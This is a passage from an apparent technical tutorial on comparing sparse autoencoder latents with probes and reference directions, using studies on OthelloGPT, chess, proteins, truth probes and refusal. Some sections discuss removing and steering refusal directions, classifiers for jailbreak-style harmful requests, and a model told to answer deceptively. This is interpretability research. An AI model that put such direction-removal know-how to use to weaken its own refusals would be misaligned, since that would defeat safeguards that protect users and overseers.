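AUROC needs no cut-off, but it penalises latents that fire on only some of the concept examples. A latent's activation is zero on any concept example it misses, so that example can at best tie with one that lacks the concept. If the latent misses a share $s$ of the concept examples, its AUROC is at most $1 - s/2$. A rule that requires an AUROC above 0.9 therefore rejects every latent with a recall of 80% or less, even one that never fires on an example without the concept.

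Whichever rule we use to choose the latent's cut-off, we should test that cut-off on fresh data, as we do the latent itself. We should choose and test the probe's cut-off the same way. If we tune the latent's cut-off for F1 but leave the probe's at a probability of 0.5, part of the difference between their scores will come from the tuning.

### Equal scores from different content

To compare a latent with a probe, it is more informative to report how many errors they share, and how many they would share by chance, than to test for a difference in accuracy. Suppose each classifies 900 of 1,000 examples correctly. They could make the same 100 errors, or they could err on entirely different examples and disagree on 200. If their errors were unrelated, they would share about 10. A test for a difference in accuracy would show no difference in any of these cases.

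This check is weak when both classifiers are nearly perfect. If each is 99% accurate, they must agree on at least 98% of the examples, even if they respond to different features. We then need harder examples to tell them apart.

Shared errors can also come from bad labels. In *Probing and steering biology across Boltz-1*, Jedryszek, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained probes on a model that predicts the three-dimensional structure of proteins. A probe for helices had an F1 of 0.85 against labels that covered every residue (a protein's building block), but only 0.41 against SwissProt, a database that labels only regions with experimental evidence. About 90% of the probe's apparent false positives in SwissProt were helices according to the fuller labels. A good helix latent would have shared many of these apparent false positives, but only because both it and the probe had correctly detected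 helices. We should therefore read a sample of shared errors before counting them.

Two classifiers can also agree on every example because both use a shortcut in the dataset, like the exclamation marks in the invented reviews. Researchers at Google DeepMind found such a shortcut in 2025 while looking for latents that detect harmful requests. One of the best latents seemed to respond to question marks. The harmless examples included questions, while the harmful ones were all instructions, so punctuation was enough to separate many of them. A probe trained on the same examples could have learned the same shortcut.

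**A control task** shows how high a score we can get without the concept. One version trains a classifier on the text alone. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) does this with short runs of words and characters from several sets of true and false statements. Accuracy was 0.46 for statements about cities, 0.65 for Spanish–English translations, and 0.99 for statements that one number is larger than another. If a latent and a truth probe both score 0.99 on the number statements, they may only be detecting the wording. The city statements are a much better test because the text-only classifier does no better than guessing on them.

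Another version repeats the whole search in a model with random weights. Karvonen and colleagues did this for their chess model, which reads games as text, by training SAEs and probes on both the model and an untrained copy. They recorded F1 for several properties of the board position.

| Property | Best latent, trained | Best latent, untrained | Probe, trained | Probe, untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
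| Player to move is in check | 1.00 | 0.13 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Player to move still has a queen | 0.96 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| Player to move can give check | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.93 | 0.19 |

The latent for being in check depends on something the model learned. The queen latent scores almost as well, but an untrained network gives nearly the same score, probably because queens tend to disappear as the game goes on. The untrained network also gives almost exactly the same score, 0.54, for being able to give check, so that score is little evidence of a partial match to a good probe.

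Karvonen and colleagues found a similar shortcut in piece locations. An SAE on the chess model's first layer, which holds little information about the board, reconstructed the board with an F1 of 0.52 when they counted pieces still on their starting squares, but only 0.01 when they excluded those pieces.

### Nine latents, 33 latents or nearly the whole board

The best-known comparison of latents and probes as classifiers uses OthelloGPT, a small language model trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. Players place discs on an 8×8 board and flip any enemy discs they trap in a line, so a square can change owners many times. Linear probes can still decode the board state from the model's activations.

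However, the labels have to suit the model. According to *How High Is 0.6?*, early linear probes for "black", "white" or "empty" reached only 0.76–0.79 accuracy, while a linear probe for "mine", "theirs" or "empty", relative to the player to move, reaches 0.99. Part of that accuracy could be reached without tracking any flips. The paper measures how well one can predict the board by assuming no disc ever flips, and finds that the probe achieves 92% of the possible improvement over that baseline.

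An Othello board has 64 squares with three possible states each, which gives 192 known directions for an SAE to find. In an early experiment posted online in 2024, a researcher counted how many of them had a matching latent. The researcher trained a new copy of OthelloGPT on 640,000 games, then trained an SAE with 1,024 latents on layer 6. The probes had an AUROC above 0.9 for every state except the 12 for the four central squares. Only nine latents had an AUROC above 0.9 for any of the remaining 180 states.

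All nine detected whether a square was empty. This is the easiest part of the task, because a square stays filled once someone has played on it. Plots of activations showed that some of the other latents that seemed to predict where a move was legal were also detecting empty squares. A legal move needs an empty square, so one latent could score well on both tasks.

The count of nine depended heavily on the SAE. The original design used the same vectors for its encoder and decoder. When the researcher trained SAEs on earlier layers and let the encoder and decoder vectors differ, the count rose to 33. *From States to Dynamics* (2026) still cites the experiment by a title that gives the original figure, 9 of 180.

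Karvonen and colleagues used the original OthelloGPT, trained on 20 million games, and larger SAEs. To measure "coverage", they found the best single latent for each state and averaged the F1 scores. To measure "board reconstruction", they used one set of games to find every latent that indicates a state with a precision of at least 0.95, then predicted that state in new games whenever any of those latents fired.

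| Result | SAE | Layer | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 of 180 states | 1,024 latents, shared encoder and decoder vectors | 6 | One latent with AUROC above 0.9 |
| 33 of 180 states | Separate encoder and decoder vectors | Earlier layers | One latent with AUROC above 0.9 |
| Coverage 0.52 | 4,096 or 8,192 latents | 6 | Mean F1 of the best single latents, with the best of ten cut-offs |
| Reconstruction 0.95 | 4,096 or 8,192 latents | 6 | F1 of boards predicted from latents with precision of at least 0.95, with the best of ten cut-offs |

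Linear probes scored 0.99 on both of Karvonen and colleagues' measures, coverage and reconstruction. SAEs scored 0.52 for coverage on the trained model and 0.27 on a model with random weights, so about half of the coverage score can be reached without training the model. The SAEs on the random-weight model scored only 0.08 for reconstruction, so the same explanation accounts for much less of the reconstruction score.

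The rise from 9 to 33 came from changing the SAE and the layer, because the criterion stayed the same. The rise from 0.52 to 0.95 came mostly from changing the criterion. Both figures are the best results from the same collection of SAEs, though possibly from different SAEs.

The choice of criterion can change the conclusion. Suppose ten latents each fire on a different tenth of the boards where a square is "mine", and on no other boards. Each latent has perfect precision but a recall of only 0.1, so its F1 is 0.18 and its AUROC is 0.55. The SAE has failed to find this state under the early experiment's rule, but has found it perfectly under the reconstruction rule, because one of the ten latents fires whenever the square is "mine".

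Real latents behave somewhat like this. Karvonen and colleagues report many that indicate a configuration of several pieces, such as a white pawn on e4 and a white knight on f3 in chess. Such a latent is reliable evidence for each piece in the configuration but misses most of the boards where that piece appears. The early experiment found an Othello latent that fired when five squares in a row, F2 to F6, were all white.

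The four results do not show steady progress from 9 states to nearly the whole board. All nine of the original latents detected empty squares, while Karvonen and colleagues counted only occupied ones. They also used F1 throughout, so their results do not show how many of their latents would have an AUROC above 0.9. The stronger OthelloGPT is probably not the main reason for the difference, because another team that trained SAEs on layer 6 of that model reported results very similar to the early experiment's.

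Critics of the early experiment objected that there was no reason to expect latents to match the probes one to one. A probe can read any linearly available information, so its success doesn't show that the model uses one unit for each square. If two squares are often "mine" together, one latent for the pair can also incur a lower sparsity penalty than two separate latents, even if the model represents the squares separately. The critics predicted that combinations of latents would classify the board well, and the reconstruction score of 0.95 supports this prediction.

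The researcher replied that this was part of the point. A model might represent the board in a way people understand, and an SAE might find many interpretable latents and still miss the representation people were looking for. Both sides can be right, because the SAE contains most of the information about the board, but someone who needs a single latent for "this square is mine" usually won't find one.

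Another version of the objection is about the probes. *How GPT Learns Layer by Layer* (2025) argues, from a comparison on OthelloGPT, that linear probes mainly find strong correlates of classification accuracy, while SAEs find more distinct features. The probe directions in OthelloGPT are probably more than correlates. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) reports 99.4% accuracy for probes on layer 5. When the study removed the probes' directions from the activations and trained new probes, accuracy fell to 33%, chance for three states. If the original probes had found only a correlate of the board, the new ones should have been able to read the board from another direction.

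The same test is useful for any claimed match. We remove the reference direction from the activations and run the encoder again. If the latent still separates the classes, it is using information that the reference direction does not contain.

### Testing on data from other sources

A latent and a probe that respond to the same concept should succeed and fail on the same new datasets. Heindrich and colleagues tested this with answerability, meaning whether a model has enough information to answer a question. They searched for answerability latents among the roughly 131,000 in an SAE for instruction-tuned Gemma 2. Their search used 2,000 questions from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset in which the passage doesn't answer some of the questions. On new SQuAD questions, the best latents at layer 31 were about 80% accurate and the linear probes about 90%.

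They then tested the same latents and probes on other kinds of questions. Several latents and the probe did well on equations, some of which could not be solved from the given values. A few latents matched the probe on IDK, a dataset similar to SQuAD. On questions about the ages of real and invented celebrities, some latents did well but the probe did badly. The latents did badly on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. These results could not have been predicted from a gap of 0.1 on SQuAD.

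When Heindrich and colleagues searched each dataset separately, they always found an SAE latent with an accuracy above 80%, but it was often different from the ones they had found with SQuAD. The SAE may have several latents for different kinds of unanswerable question and no single latent for answerability in general. Someone who tested only on SQuAD could easily have labeled a latent for one kind of question as a general answerability latent.

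Ten probes trained on different samples of SQuAD pointed in very similar directions, but their accuracy on the other datasets varied a lot. A single probe's failure on new data is weak evidence about a latent, so repeating the comparison with several probes helps.

Heindrich and colleagues also compared directions and found that the best latents had low cosine similarity with the probes, but that groups of up to five latents became more similar to the probes as they grew. They take this as weak evidence that a probe learns a specialised direction that more general latents can combine to form. A simpler explanation is that they fitted each group to the same labels as the probe, so adding latents gave the fit more freedom to approach the probe's solution. Larger groups were also more accurate on SQuAD but did no better on other datasets than the best single latent.

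Probes had a clearer advantage in Google DeepMind's work on harmful requests. After removing the differences in formatting, the researchers trained classifiers on layer 20 of the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B and tested them on requests from other sources, including some with new jailbreaks (additions to a prompt meant to get around a model's refusals). A linear probe was almost perfect on both the familiar and the new data, while the best single latent did worse on both. Training the SAE further on conversations narrowed the gap but did not close it.

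Classifiers with five or more latents came close to the probe on familiar data but did worse than the probe on the new data. The researchers had expected them to do better on the new data, because they thought a classifier limited to a few latents would be less able to learn accidental features of the training examples.

The result is a reason not to replace a harm probe with a latent, but what it implies about SAEs is less clear. Some researchers argue that even a perfect SAE might not produce better classifiers on new data, because the labels may not correspond to a small number of the model's own concepts. For example, if the model's concept of harm differs slightly from the benchmark's, a latent that captured the model's concept exactly would score lower than a probe trained on the benchmark's labels. To distinguish this from a faulty latent, we could look at examples where the latent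 and the probe disagree and check whether the latent predicts the model's behaviour, such as its refusals, better than the probe does.

### When no single latent is good enough

In the protein model, Jedryszek and colleagues compared probes with the best single latent for each type of local structure. At the output of the model's main processing stage, the probe had an F1 of 0.85 for helices, and the best latent had 0.73. For strands, the figures were 0.82 and 0.51. The comparison was biased towards the latents, because the researchers scored the probes on new proteins but chose the best of 2,048 latents on the same data they used to score it.

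A probe trained on all the latents together recovered about 97% of the original probe's F1, so the SAE still contained the strand information, apparently divided among many latents. This SAE used 256 of its 2,048 latents on every residue, a much larger share than is usual for SAEs trained on language models, so a sparser SAE might have had a better strand latent.

F1 is nonstandard in this study. Precision counts residues, but recall counts whole regions, and a region counts as found if the latent or probe fires on a single residue in it. If a latent fires on exactly one residue in every 20-residue helix and nowhere else, its F1 is 1 by this measure but about 0.10 by the standard one. The scores can be used to compare the study's probes with its latents, but not to compare either with results from other papers.

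Jedryszek and colleagues also added the directions to the model's activations to see whether good classifiers could change the predicted structure.

| Direction added | F1 on the test proteins | Change in that structure's share of residues |
|---|---|---|
| Helix probe | 0.83 | +3.9 percentage points |
| Coil probe | 0.88 | +6.1 percentage points |
| Strand probe | 0.78 | −0.1 percentage points |

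The changes are relative to a random direction of the same size. When the strand probe identified a strand, it was right 93% of the time, but adding its direction did not produce strands at any of the 13 layers the researchers tried. They suggest that the model keeps strand pairing in a separate representation of pairs of residues, which their edit could not affect. Removing the helix or coil direction changed the share of that structure by at most 0.4 percentage points.

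The latents' F1 scores also did not predict whether they could be used for steering. The best latents for helix and coil had almost the same F1, 0.72 and 0.71. Adding the helix latent's decoder direction increased the number of helices, but adding the coil latent's decoder direction had no effect on coils.

A single latent may also classify poorly because of the SAE's design. *Size Doesn't Matter* compared its cosine-scoring encoder with an ordinary one in SAEs with 65,536 latents on layer 18 of Qwen3-8B, and the best single latent was about 14 percentage points more accurate with the cosine encoder. An ordinary encoder gives higher scores to longer activation vectors, so latents that respond to length can take the place of latents that respond to content. Most of the improvement came from latents that the ordinary SAE had not learned. A researcher with only the ordinary SAE might have wrongly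 concluded that the model had no unit for those concepts.

Standard checks would not have revealed the problem, because an automatic test judged about a fifth of the latents interpretable in both designs. The improvement was largest for identifying languages and code, but for sentiment the ordinary SAE was better by 3.5 percentage points. It therefore makes sense to try at least two SAE designs before reporting that a concept has no matching latent.

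*Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders* shows how much the design can matter in an image model. The study tested SAEs with 16,384 latents on 151 object classes, such as "person" and "toilet". It counted a class as rediscovered if the best latent for that class had an average precision of at least 0.3. Average precision is the area under the curve we get by plotting precision against recall as we lower the cut-off. Random scores give an average precision about equal to the class's share of the image patches. An average precision of 0.3 is therefore far above chance for a rare class, but a latent at that level is still a poor detector.

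| Method | Classes rediscovered, of 151 |
|---|---|
| k-means clustering | 4 |
| Principal component analysis | 12 |
| Basic SAE | 40 |
| SAE with nested dictionaries | 61 |
| SAE with nested dictionaries and a fixed number of active latents | 87 |

The SAE that rediscovered the most classes reconstructed less accurately than the basic SAE. Changing the image model had an even larger effect than changing the SAE. The same SAE design on another image model gave the best reconstruction of any run, but the number of rediscovered classes fell from 87 to 14.

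The choice of score also matters. The study measured "purity" by taking the 16 image patches on which a unit responds most strongly and checking how many share a label. K-means had a purity of 0.795, higher than the basic SAE's 0.748, although it rediscovered only four classes. A unit can have 16 very similar top examples and still miss nearly every other example of the class. Papers often illustrate a latent with its strongest activations, but these are weak evidence for a match for the same reason, since readers can learn almost nothing about recall from them.

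## Compare what happens when each is removed or added

A latent and a reference direction can sort the same examples equally well even if the model uses neither of them. To find out whether they do the same work, we have to change the model's activations while it runs and compare the results:

1. Choose an output to measure, such as the gap between the model's scores for "True" and "False", and check that removing or adding the reference direction changes it.
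2. Remove the latent and the reference direction in separate runs, on the same examples and at the same layer.
3. Add each of them at a range of strengths, keeping the changes equal in size.
4. Do the same with control directions.
5. Compare the effects on single examples and on other outputs, as well as the averages.

The first step matters because two interventions that both have no effect agree perfectly, and almost any two directions would agree in this way if the output depended on neither.

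### Put the two ablations on the same footing

Suppose the latent's decoder direction $d_i$ is exactly the reference direction $u$, with length 1. Latent ablation then subtracts $f_i u$, while directional ablation subtracts $(u \cdot h)\,u$. By the earlier decomposition of the activation,

$$u \cdot h = f_i + \sum_{j \neq i} f_j\,(u \cdot d_j) + u \cdot b + u \cdot \varepsilon .$$

Directional ablation therefore also removes what the other latents, the decoder bias and the reconstruction error contribute along $u$. If the latent's activation is 4 and the other terms add up to 6, latent ablation removes 4 and directional ablation removes 10. On an input where the latent is inactive, latent ablation removes nothing, but directional ablation might still remove 6. Latent ablation tests whether the model depends on this latent's contribution, while directional ablation tests whether it depends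 on the component along $u$ from any source.

To find out whether a difference in effect comes from the vectors or from the operations, we can apply each operation to both vectors:

| Operation | Latent's decoder direction | Reference direction |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the whole component, on every input | $h - (d_i \cdot h)\,d_i$ | $h - (u \cdot h)\,u$ |
| Remove only as much as the latent's activation | $h - f_i\,d_i$ | $h - f_i\,u$ |

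Each row of the table is one operation, and each column is one vector. For latent A in the invented model, both entries in the top row lower the score for "great" by 5 on average, and both in the bottom row lower it by 0.95. Both rows use the same vectors, so the whole gap between them comes from inputs where A is silent. On the one input in ten where A fires, all four interventions lower the score by 9.5 on average. It therefore helps to report the effects separately for inputs where the latent fires, along with the share of such inputs.

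Directional ablation also sets the component along $u$ to zero, which may be an abnormal value. If the component lies between 40 and 60 on ordinary text, zero is far outside the range later layers normally receive, and the output may change simply because the activation is unusual. Replacing the component with its average $m$ over ordinary text, which gives $h - (u \cdot h - m)\,u$, avoids this. Most latents don't have this problem because they are already zero on most tokens.

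### Match the steering and sweep its strength

For steering, we rescale both vectors to length 1, so that the same strength $\alpha$ changes the model's activation by the same amount. Some researchers instead clamp a latent, holding its activation at a fixed value $\alpha$. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, do this while keeping the reconstruction error, so the edit adds $(\alpha - f_i)\,d_i$ to the model's activation. This change is smaller where the latent already fires, so clamping is not directly comparable with adding a constant multiple of a reference direction.

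Two changes of equal size can still differ in where they act. In *When Are Sparse Feature Interventions Actually Localized?*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) compared removing groups of refusal-related latents with editing activations along a single refusal direction. They measured how large a change each edit needed for the same effect, and how much effect each had for the same size of change. In Gemma-2-9B, the latents seemed to have more effect for the same total change, but the SAE edit acted on one layer while the single-direction edit spread its change across all layers. When the researchers restricted the single-direction edit to the SAE's layer, it had the larger effect at every matched size. The result was the same when they restricted it to the subspace spanned by the latents' decoder directions. In Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-27B, the latents kept a large advantage, but only over the all-layer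 edit, the comparison that was misleading in Gemma-2-9B.

The strength also has to vary, because the best value differs between directions. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) tried 14 strengths for each concept in *AXBENCH*, a benchmark for detecting concepts and steering towards them. A language model rated every steered response from 0 to 2 on whether it contained the concept, whether it followed the instruction, and whether it was fluent. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three ratings, which is zero if any of them is zero, so a response that just repeats the concept word scores zero. The researchers chose the best strength on half of the instructions and scored it on the other half.

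Stronger steering always made responses follow instructions less well. In the earlier layers tested, the concept rating rose with steering strength and then fell. At any one strength, a latent might look better than the reference only because the reference is past its peak. Plotting the concept rating against the fluency or instruction rating across all strengths gives a fairer comparison.

Fluency checks also catch false successes. Luo and colleagues found that removing many latents at once could produce garbled text that an automatic judge counted as the behaviour they were looking for. They therefore counted only coherent responses and checked the results with a second judge, which did not confirm most of the apparent effect in Gemma-2-2B.

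Adding or removing random directions of the same length shows how much any change of that size disturbs the model. This control is easy to beat, because a random direction lies mostly along axes where activations hardly vary and which may barely affect later layers. Decoder directions of other latents that fire about as often as the one being tested are a harder control. To measure side effects, we can run the same interventions on unrelated text and record how much the next-token distribution changes.

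### Separate the shared part from the rest

A latent that steers as well as the reference may do so with a part of its vector that the reference doesn't contain. If the cosine similarity between $d_i$ and $u$ is 0.6, then

$$d_i = 0.6\,u + 0.8\,n,$$

where $n$ has length 1 and is at right angles to $u$. Of the latent's squared length, 64% lies off the reference.

Let $g$ be the gradient of the output, so that $g \cdot v$ is the effect per unit of a small push along $v$. The latent's effect is then

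$$g \cdot d_i = 0.6\,(g \cdot u) + 0.8\,(g \cdot n).$$

Suppose $g \cdot u = 1$. If $n$ has no effect, the latent steers 60% as strongly as the reference. If $g \cdot n = 0.5$, the latent's effect is $0.6 + 0.4 = 1$, the same as the reference's, although 40% of it comes from $n$.

We can tell these cases apart by steering with $0.6\,\alpha u$ and $0.8\,\alpha n$ in separate runs. If $n$ alone has much of the latent's effect, equal steering is poor evidence of a match. The two effects may not add up to the latent's effect, because a gradient describes only small changes and steering usually uses large ones.

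### A truth probe and sixteen latents

Tiwari and colleagues compared removing a truth probe's direction with removing SAE latents chosen in several ways. They gave Gemma-2-9B-Instruct factual statements, told it to answer deceptively, and recorded the gap between its scores for "True" and "False". They counted an answer as flipped if this gap changed sign. The probe's direction separated true statements from false ones with an AUROC of 0.98 at layer 20, where the SAE was trained.

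They ranked the SAE's 16,384 latents by alignment (the size of the inner product between the decoder direction and the probe) and by sensitivity (the average size of the gradient of the True–False gap with respect to the latent's activation). Only two latents were in the top 16 of both rankings, and only 22 were in the top 200 of both. That is more overlap than chance would give, but most of the top latents differ between the two rankings.

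| Removed at layer 20 | Answers flipped |
|---|---|
| Whole probe direction | 18.1% |
| 16 latents high in both rankings | 12.1% |
| 16 latents best aligned with the probe | 6.8% |
| 16 random latents | 0.7% |

These are averages over five runs with 600 statements each. The 6.1% given earlier for the best-aligned latents comes from a different set of runs. The 16 latents with the highest sensitivity flipped only 5.4% of answers, so neither alignment nor sensitivity was a good guide by itself.

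Removing the aligned latents affected the model's answers less than removing the latents high in both rankings, even though it took away more of the activation's length (13.9% compared with 5.7%) and changed the probe's own score about three times as much. The size of the change therefore does not explain the gap between the two groups.

Removing latent $i$ changes the probe's score by $-f_i\,(w \cdot d_i)$ and, to a first approximation, changes the model's output by $-f_i\,(g \cdot d_i)$. Alignment measures $w \cdot d_i$, which doesn't predict $g \cdot d_i$ well unless the probe points along the gradient. Both rankings also leave out the activation $f_i$. Tiwari and colleagues suggest that the latents high in both lists did better because they were both active and aligned. But the sensitivity ranking correlated only 0.07 with how active the latents were, so this explanation is doubtful.

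Cancellation is probably part of the explanation. Both rankings ignore signs, so a set can mix latents that push towards "True" with latents that push towards "False". As Tiwari and colleagues removed more of the latents high in both rankings, the share of flipped answers rose to 31% at 96 latents, then fell to 10% at 126. They attribute the fall to lower-ranked latents that pushed the other way.

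The 31% also shows that removing latents can flip more answers than removing the whole probe direction. The paper describes the 16 latents as recovering two thirds of the direction's effect, but removing 54 latents in another run flipped 26.9% of answers, well above the direction's 18.1%. Decoder directions contain a lot besides the probe direction, and removing the latents removes that too. The 12.1% flipped by removing the 16 latents is therefore not necessarily part of the 18.1%, and the rates alone don't show whether the same statements flipped.

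In one test with 800 statements, 86 answers changed from "True" to "False" and only four changed the other way, so the flips were not random noise. The gap between the sets was smaller in a stricter test that ranked the latents on half of the statements and removed them on the other half. Removing 28 latents that ranked high on both alignment and sensitivity flipped 12.2% of answers, while removing 28 that were aligned but not sensitive flipped 8.5%.

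The study covers one model, one layer, one SAE and one task, and it always removed latents in groups. It used directional ablation for the probe and latent ablation for the latents, so some of the difference in their effects may come from the type of ablation. Still, it gives a clear counterexample to the idea that the latents best aligned with a probe affect the model most.

### The verdict can depend on the output

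A latent can pass every test as a detector without affecting the output that a researcher measures. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* gives an unusually clean example, because the part of the model that predicts a particle's direction receives only a single activation vector, so nothing can bypass an edit to that vector.

*Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* identified a latent that fires on bright events with little noise. The latent separated these from dim, noisy events with an AUROC of 0.91, and with an AUROC of 0.79 after the researchers matched the events on brightness and other properties. Removing it increased the error in the predicted direction by only 0.034 degrees, compared with 0.024 degrees for unrelated latents that fire about as often. Replacing the whole vector with its average, by contrast, changed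 the prediction by 56 degrees. Writing the latent's typical value for clean events into noisy ones had no effect.

The researchers then trained a second small network on the same vectors to predict how large the direction error would be. Removing the same latent now raised the predicted error by roughly a third, far more than removing the controls did. This held for the corresponding latents in all four SAEs trained with different random seeds. Since the latent's effect depended on which network was trained on the vectors, a claim that the model "uses" a latent has to specify the output it is used for.

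If we had compared this latent with a probe for clean events using only the direction output, the latent would have had no effect, and any probe direction that also had no effect would have looked like a perfect match. We would need the second output to test them properly.

Another latent from the study shows why a large effect from ablation can be misleading. It fires on most events, and its average activation rises with brightness, but it failed the tests for a brightness detector. Setting it to zero increased the direction error by 15.0 degrees on bright, clean events, but raising it above its normal value made the predictions worse too. If the direction network simply used the latent as a measure of brightness, raising and lowering it should change the prediction in different ways. The V-shaped response suggests that any departure from the normal value damages the activation. Testing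 several values above and below normal can reveal this pattern, which a single ablation would miss.

### Latents that detect a concept and latents that write it

Even latents that clearly affect the output may not produce the concept they detect. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) measured detection and production separately in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*. They found the 20 tokens that a latent's decoder direction promotes most when projected directly onto the model's vocabulary. The input score is the share of the latent's most strongly activating tokens that are among these 20. For the output score, they increased the latent's activation while the model read "In my experience," and measured how likely and how highly ranked the best of the 20 tokens became.

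Of the 100 latents scored from each layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, few had both a high input score and a high output score. High input scores were typical of the first half of the layers and high output scores of the last third. One latent in layer 8 fired on words like "primary". Steering with it did not make the model write about primary things, but at high strength it made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". A latent in layer 22 had an input score of zero, but steering with it produced a coherent sentence about hair.

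The input score requires a latent to fire on the same tokens that it promotes, so a latent that detects sarcasm perfectly could score zero. The results therefore show that the text on which a latent fires can be a poor guide to what steering with it will produce, but they don't show that good detectors rarely steer.

AxBench tests this on a larger scale with 500 concepts at each of four layers in two Gemma 2 models. Wu and colleagues measured both detection and steering for each method:

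| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Latent chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Latent chosen by AUROC | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |

The probe and the difference in means were equally good detectors, but the difference in means steered more than twice as well. We would expect this if the probe is a filter and the difference in means is a pattern. Choosing latents by AUROC brought their detection close to the probe's but slightly lowered their steering score. We would have learned almost nothing about steering by comparing a latent and a probe only as classifiers.

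Researchers disagree about how well these numbers represent SAEs. The concepts came from automatically written descriptions of latents. Many of these descriptions were shallow or wrong, and steering with a latent towards a concept it doesn't represent will fail. Arad and colleagues argue that much of the problem was the choice of latents. After they dropped latents with output scores below 0.1, the steering score in the 9B model reached 0.546 at layer 20 and 0.470 at layer 31, compared with 0.191 and 0.140 reported by Wu and colleagues.

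Only part of that improvement came from the filter. When Arad and colleagues repeated the original experiment without filtering, they already got 0.293 and 0.387, so the filter raised the scores by factors of about 1.9 and 1.2, less than the two to three times reported in their abstract. Each concept in the benchmark also has its own latent, so filtering out latents removes the concepts that are hardest to steer towards. The averages for the other methods still include those concepts.

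The rebuttal by Jørgensen and Hansen is stronger evidence that latents that detect a topic can also steer a model toward it. They used posts from Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their questions by topic, and looked for latents whose firing matched a tag. They kept the 50 best latent-tag pairs for each forum. Steering Gemma 2 9B with these latents was about as effective in several forums as LoRA, which trains a small set of additional weights, although prompting still did better. Their method included a filter based on Arad and colleagues' output score, but removing it made little difference. Latents chosen only because they fired on posts with a certain tag usually made the model write about that topic.

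These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the studies chose their concepts differently. AxBench starts with a given list of concepts and measures how well an SAE can steer towards them. Jørgensen and Hansen started with a large set of latents and tags and kept the pairs that agreed best. Someone testing a latent against a particular probe is closer to the AxBench situation, because the concept comes first and the SAE may not have a good latent for it. But if the latent detects the concept very well, the rebuttal gives some reason to expect that it will also steer. Neither study shows whether a particular latent and a particular reference direction steer in the same way. Wu and colleagues found that the difference in means beat the latent on 58.7% of concepts, counting ties as half, so the latent often did better even though the difference in means was better on average.

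In *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, Liu, Wang and Zou (2026) report a strong correlation between a latent's similarity to a probe and how well it steers, but they did not measure steering for each latent. They ranked latents by statistics such as the difference in mean activation, treated a high rank as a sign of good steering, and found that highly ranked latents tended to have a higher cosine with the probe. This result therefore doesn't show that the cosine predicts the causal test.

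Their other results show that rank is an unreliable substitute. Steering with more of the top-ranked latents stopped helping or made things worse beyond some point, and some partly random selections did better than the top 100. The probes were also poor steering vectors in Gemma 2 2B. On a task that tests whether the model follows the prompt or its own knowledge, steering with the probe succeeded 42.4% of the time, compared with 41.1% without steering and 60.3% with a difference in means. Similarity to the probe therefore can't be what makes a latent steer well, at least in that model. In Llama 2 7B, the probe steered slightly better than the difference in means on all three tasks.

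Liu and colleagues' method adds latents similar to the top-ranked ones. This usually improved steering by a few percentage points or less, and it worked better than adding random candidates. The result suggests that latents with similar decoder directions often have similar effects, which is a weaker claim than the one about probes.

### When different directions have the same effect

So far, causal tests have mostly been stricter than comparing angles or classifiers, but they can also be too lenient. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* computed 11 directions from different kinds of refusal, such as declining a harmful request or pointing out that a question lacks necessary information. Typical cosines between them were 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were nearly at right angles. Yet adding any of the 11 to Gemma 2 9B had nearly the same effect on how often it refused. The model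 refused 92% to 100% of the prompts it should refuse, and 93% to 100% of harmless ones.

Part of this agreement is a ceiling effect. When steering is strong enough to make the model refuse nearly everything, any two directions that promote refusal will look the same. The study also tested weaker steering, and the directions for incomplete or unsupported requests took effect slightly more gradually but followed the same general pattern.

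The directions were easier to tell apart on other measures. Some produced refusals stressing that the model isn't human, others brief expressions of confusion, and others professional disclaimers. The effects of removing the directions also varied much more than the effects of adding them. For instance, removing the direction for safety refusals left many refusals of other kinds in place. The study found a core of latents that are active in all kinds of refusal, and more specialised ones, which would explain why adding different directions has similar overall effects.

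Two different directions can have the same effect on one output. To a first approximation, the effect of a direction $v$ is $g \cdot v$, where $g$ is the gradient of the output, so all directions with the same component along $g$ have the same effect. For example, two unit vectors that each have a cosine of 0.5 with $g$ affect the output equally, although their cosine with each other can be anywhere from $-0.5$ to 1.

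In the invented model, the score for "great" is $x + z$, so steering cannot distinguish latent D, which lies along $z$, from the reference direction, which lies along $x$. Average removal effects cannot distinguish them either, because both removals lower the score by 5 on average. Comparing the effects of removal input by input does distinguish them, because the drop on each input is $x$ for the reference and $z$ for the latent, and these are unrelated.

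Removing both directions at once is another way to tell them apart. If two interventions remove the same thing, removing both should have no more effect than removing one. In the invented model, removing both lowers the score by 10 on average. When real directions are not at right angles, we should remove the whole plane they span, because removing one after the other would put back some of the first.

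Measuring more outputs makes an accidental agreement less likely. We can record how each intervention changes the scores of all tokens in the vocabulary over a few hundred prompts, then correlate the changes. To estimate how high this correlation could be, we can make the same comparison between two reference directions computed from separate halves of the labelled data. If their effects correlate at only 0.8, we shouldn't expect the latent's effects to match the reference direction's more closely.

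### Orthogonal directions can still affect each other

If $v$ and $r$ are at right angles, removing $v$ from an activation leaves the component along $r$ unchanged at that layer, but can change it at later layers. Suppose $v$ and $r$ lie along the first and second coordinate axes, and the next layer adds the first coordinate to the second. It turns $(2, 3)$ into $(2, 5)$. If we remove $v$ first, the layer's input is $(0, 3)$ and its output is also $(0, 3)$, so the second coordinate of the output is 3 instead of 5.

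In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) took a difference-in-means direction for refusal in Gemma 2 2B and trained a second direction, at right angles to the first, that also influenced refusal. Removing either direction weakened the other in later layers.

They therefore proposed a stricter condition, representational independence. Let $h^{(l)}$ be the activation at layer $l$ in a normal run, and $h^{(l)}_{-v}$ the activation in a run with $v$ removed. Two directions $r$ and $v$ are representationally independent over a set of layers if, at every layer in the set,

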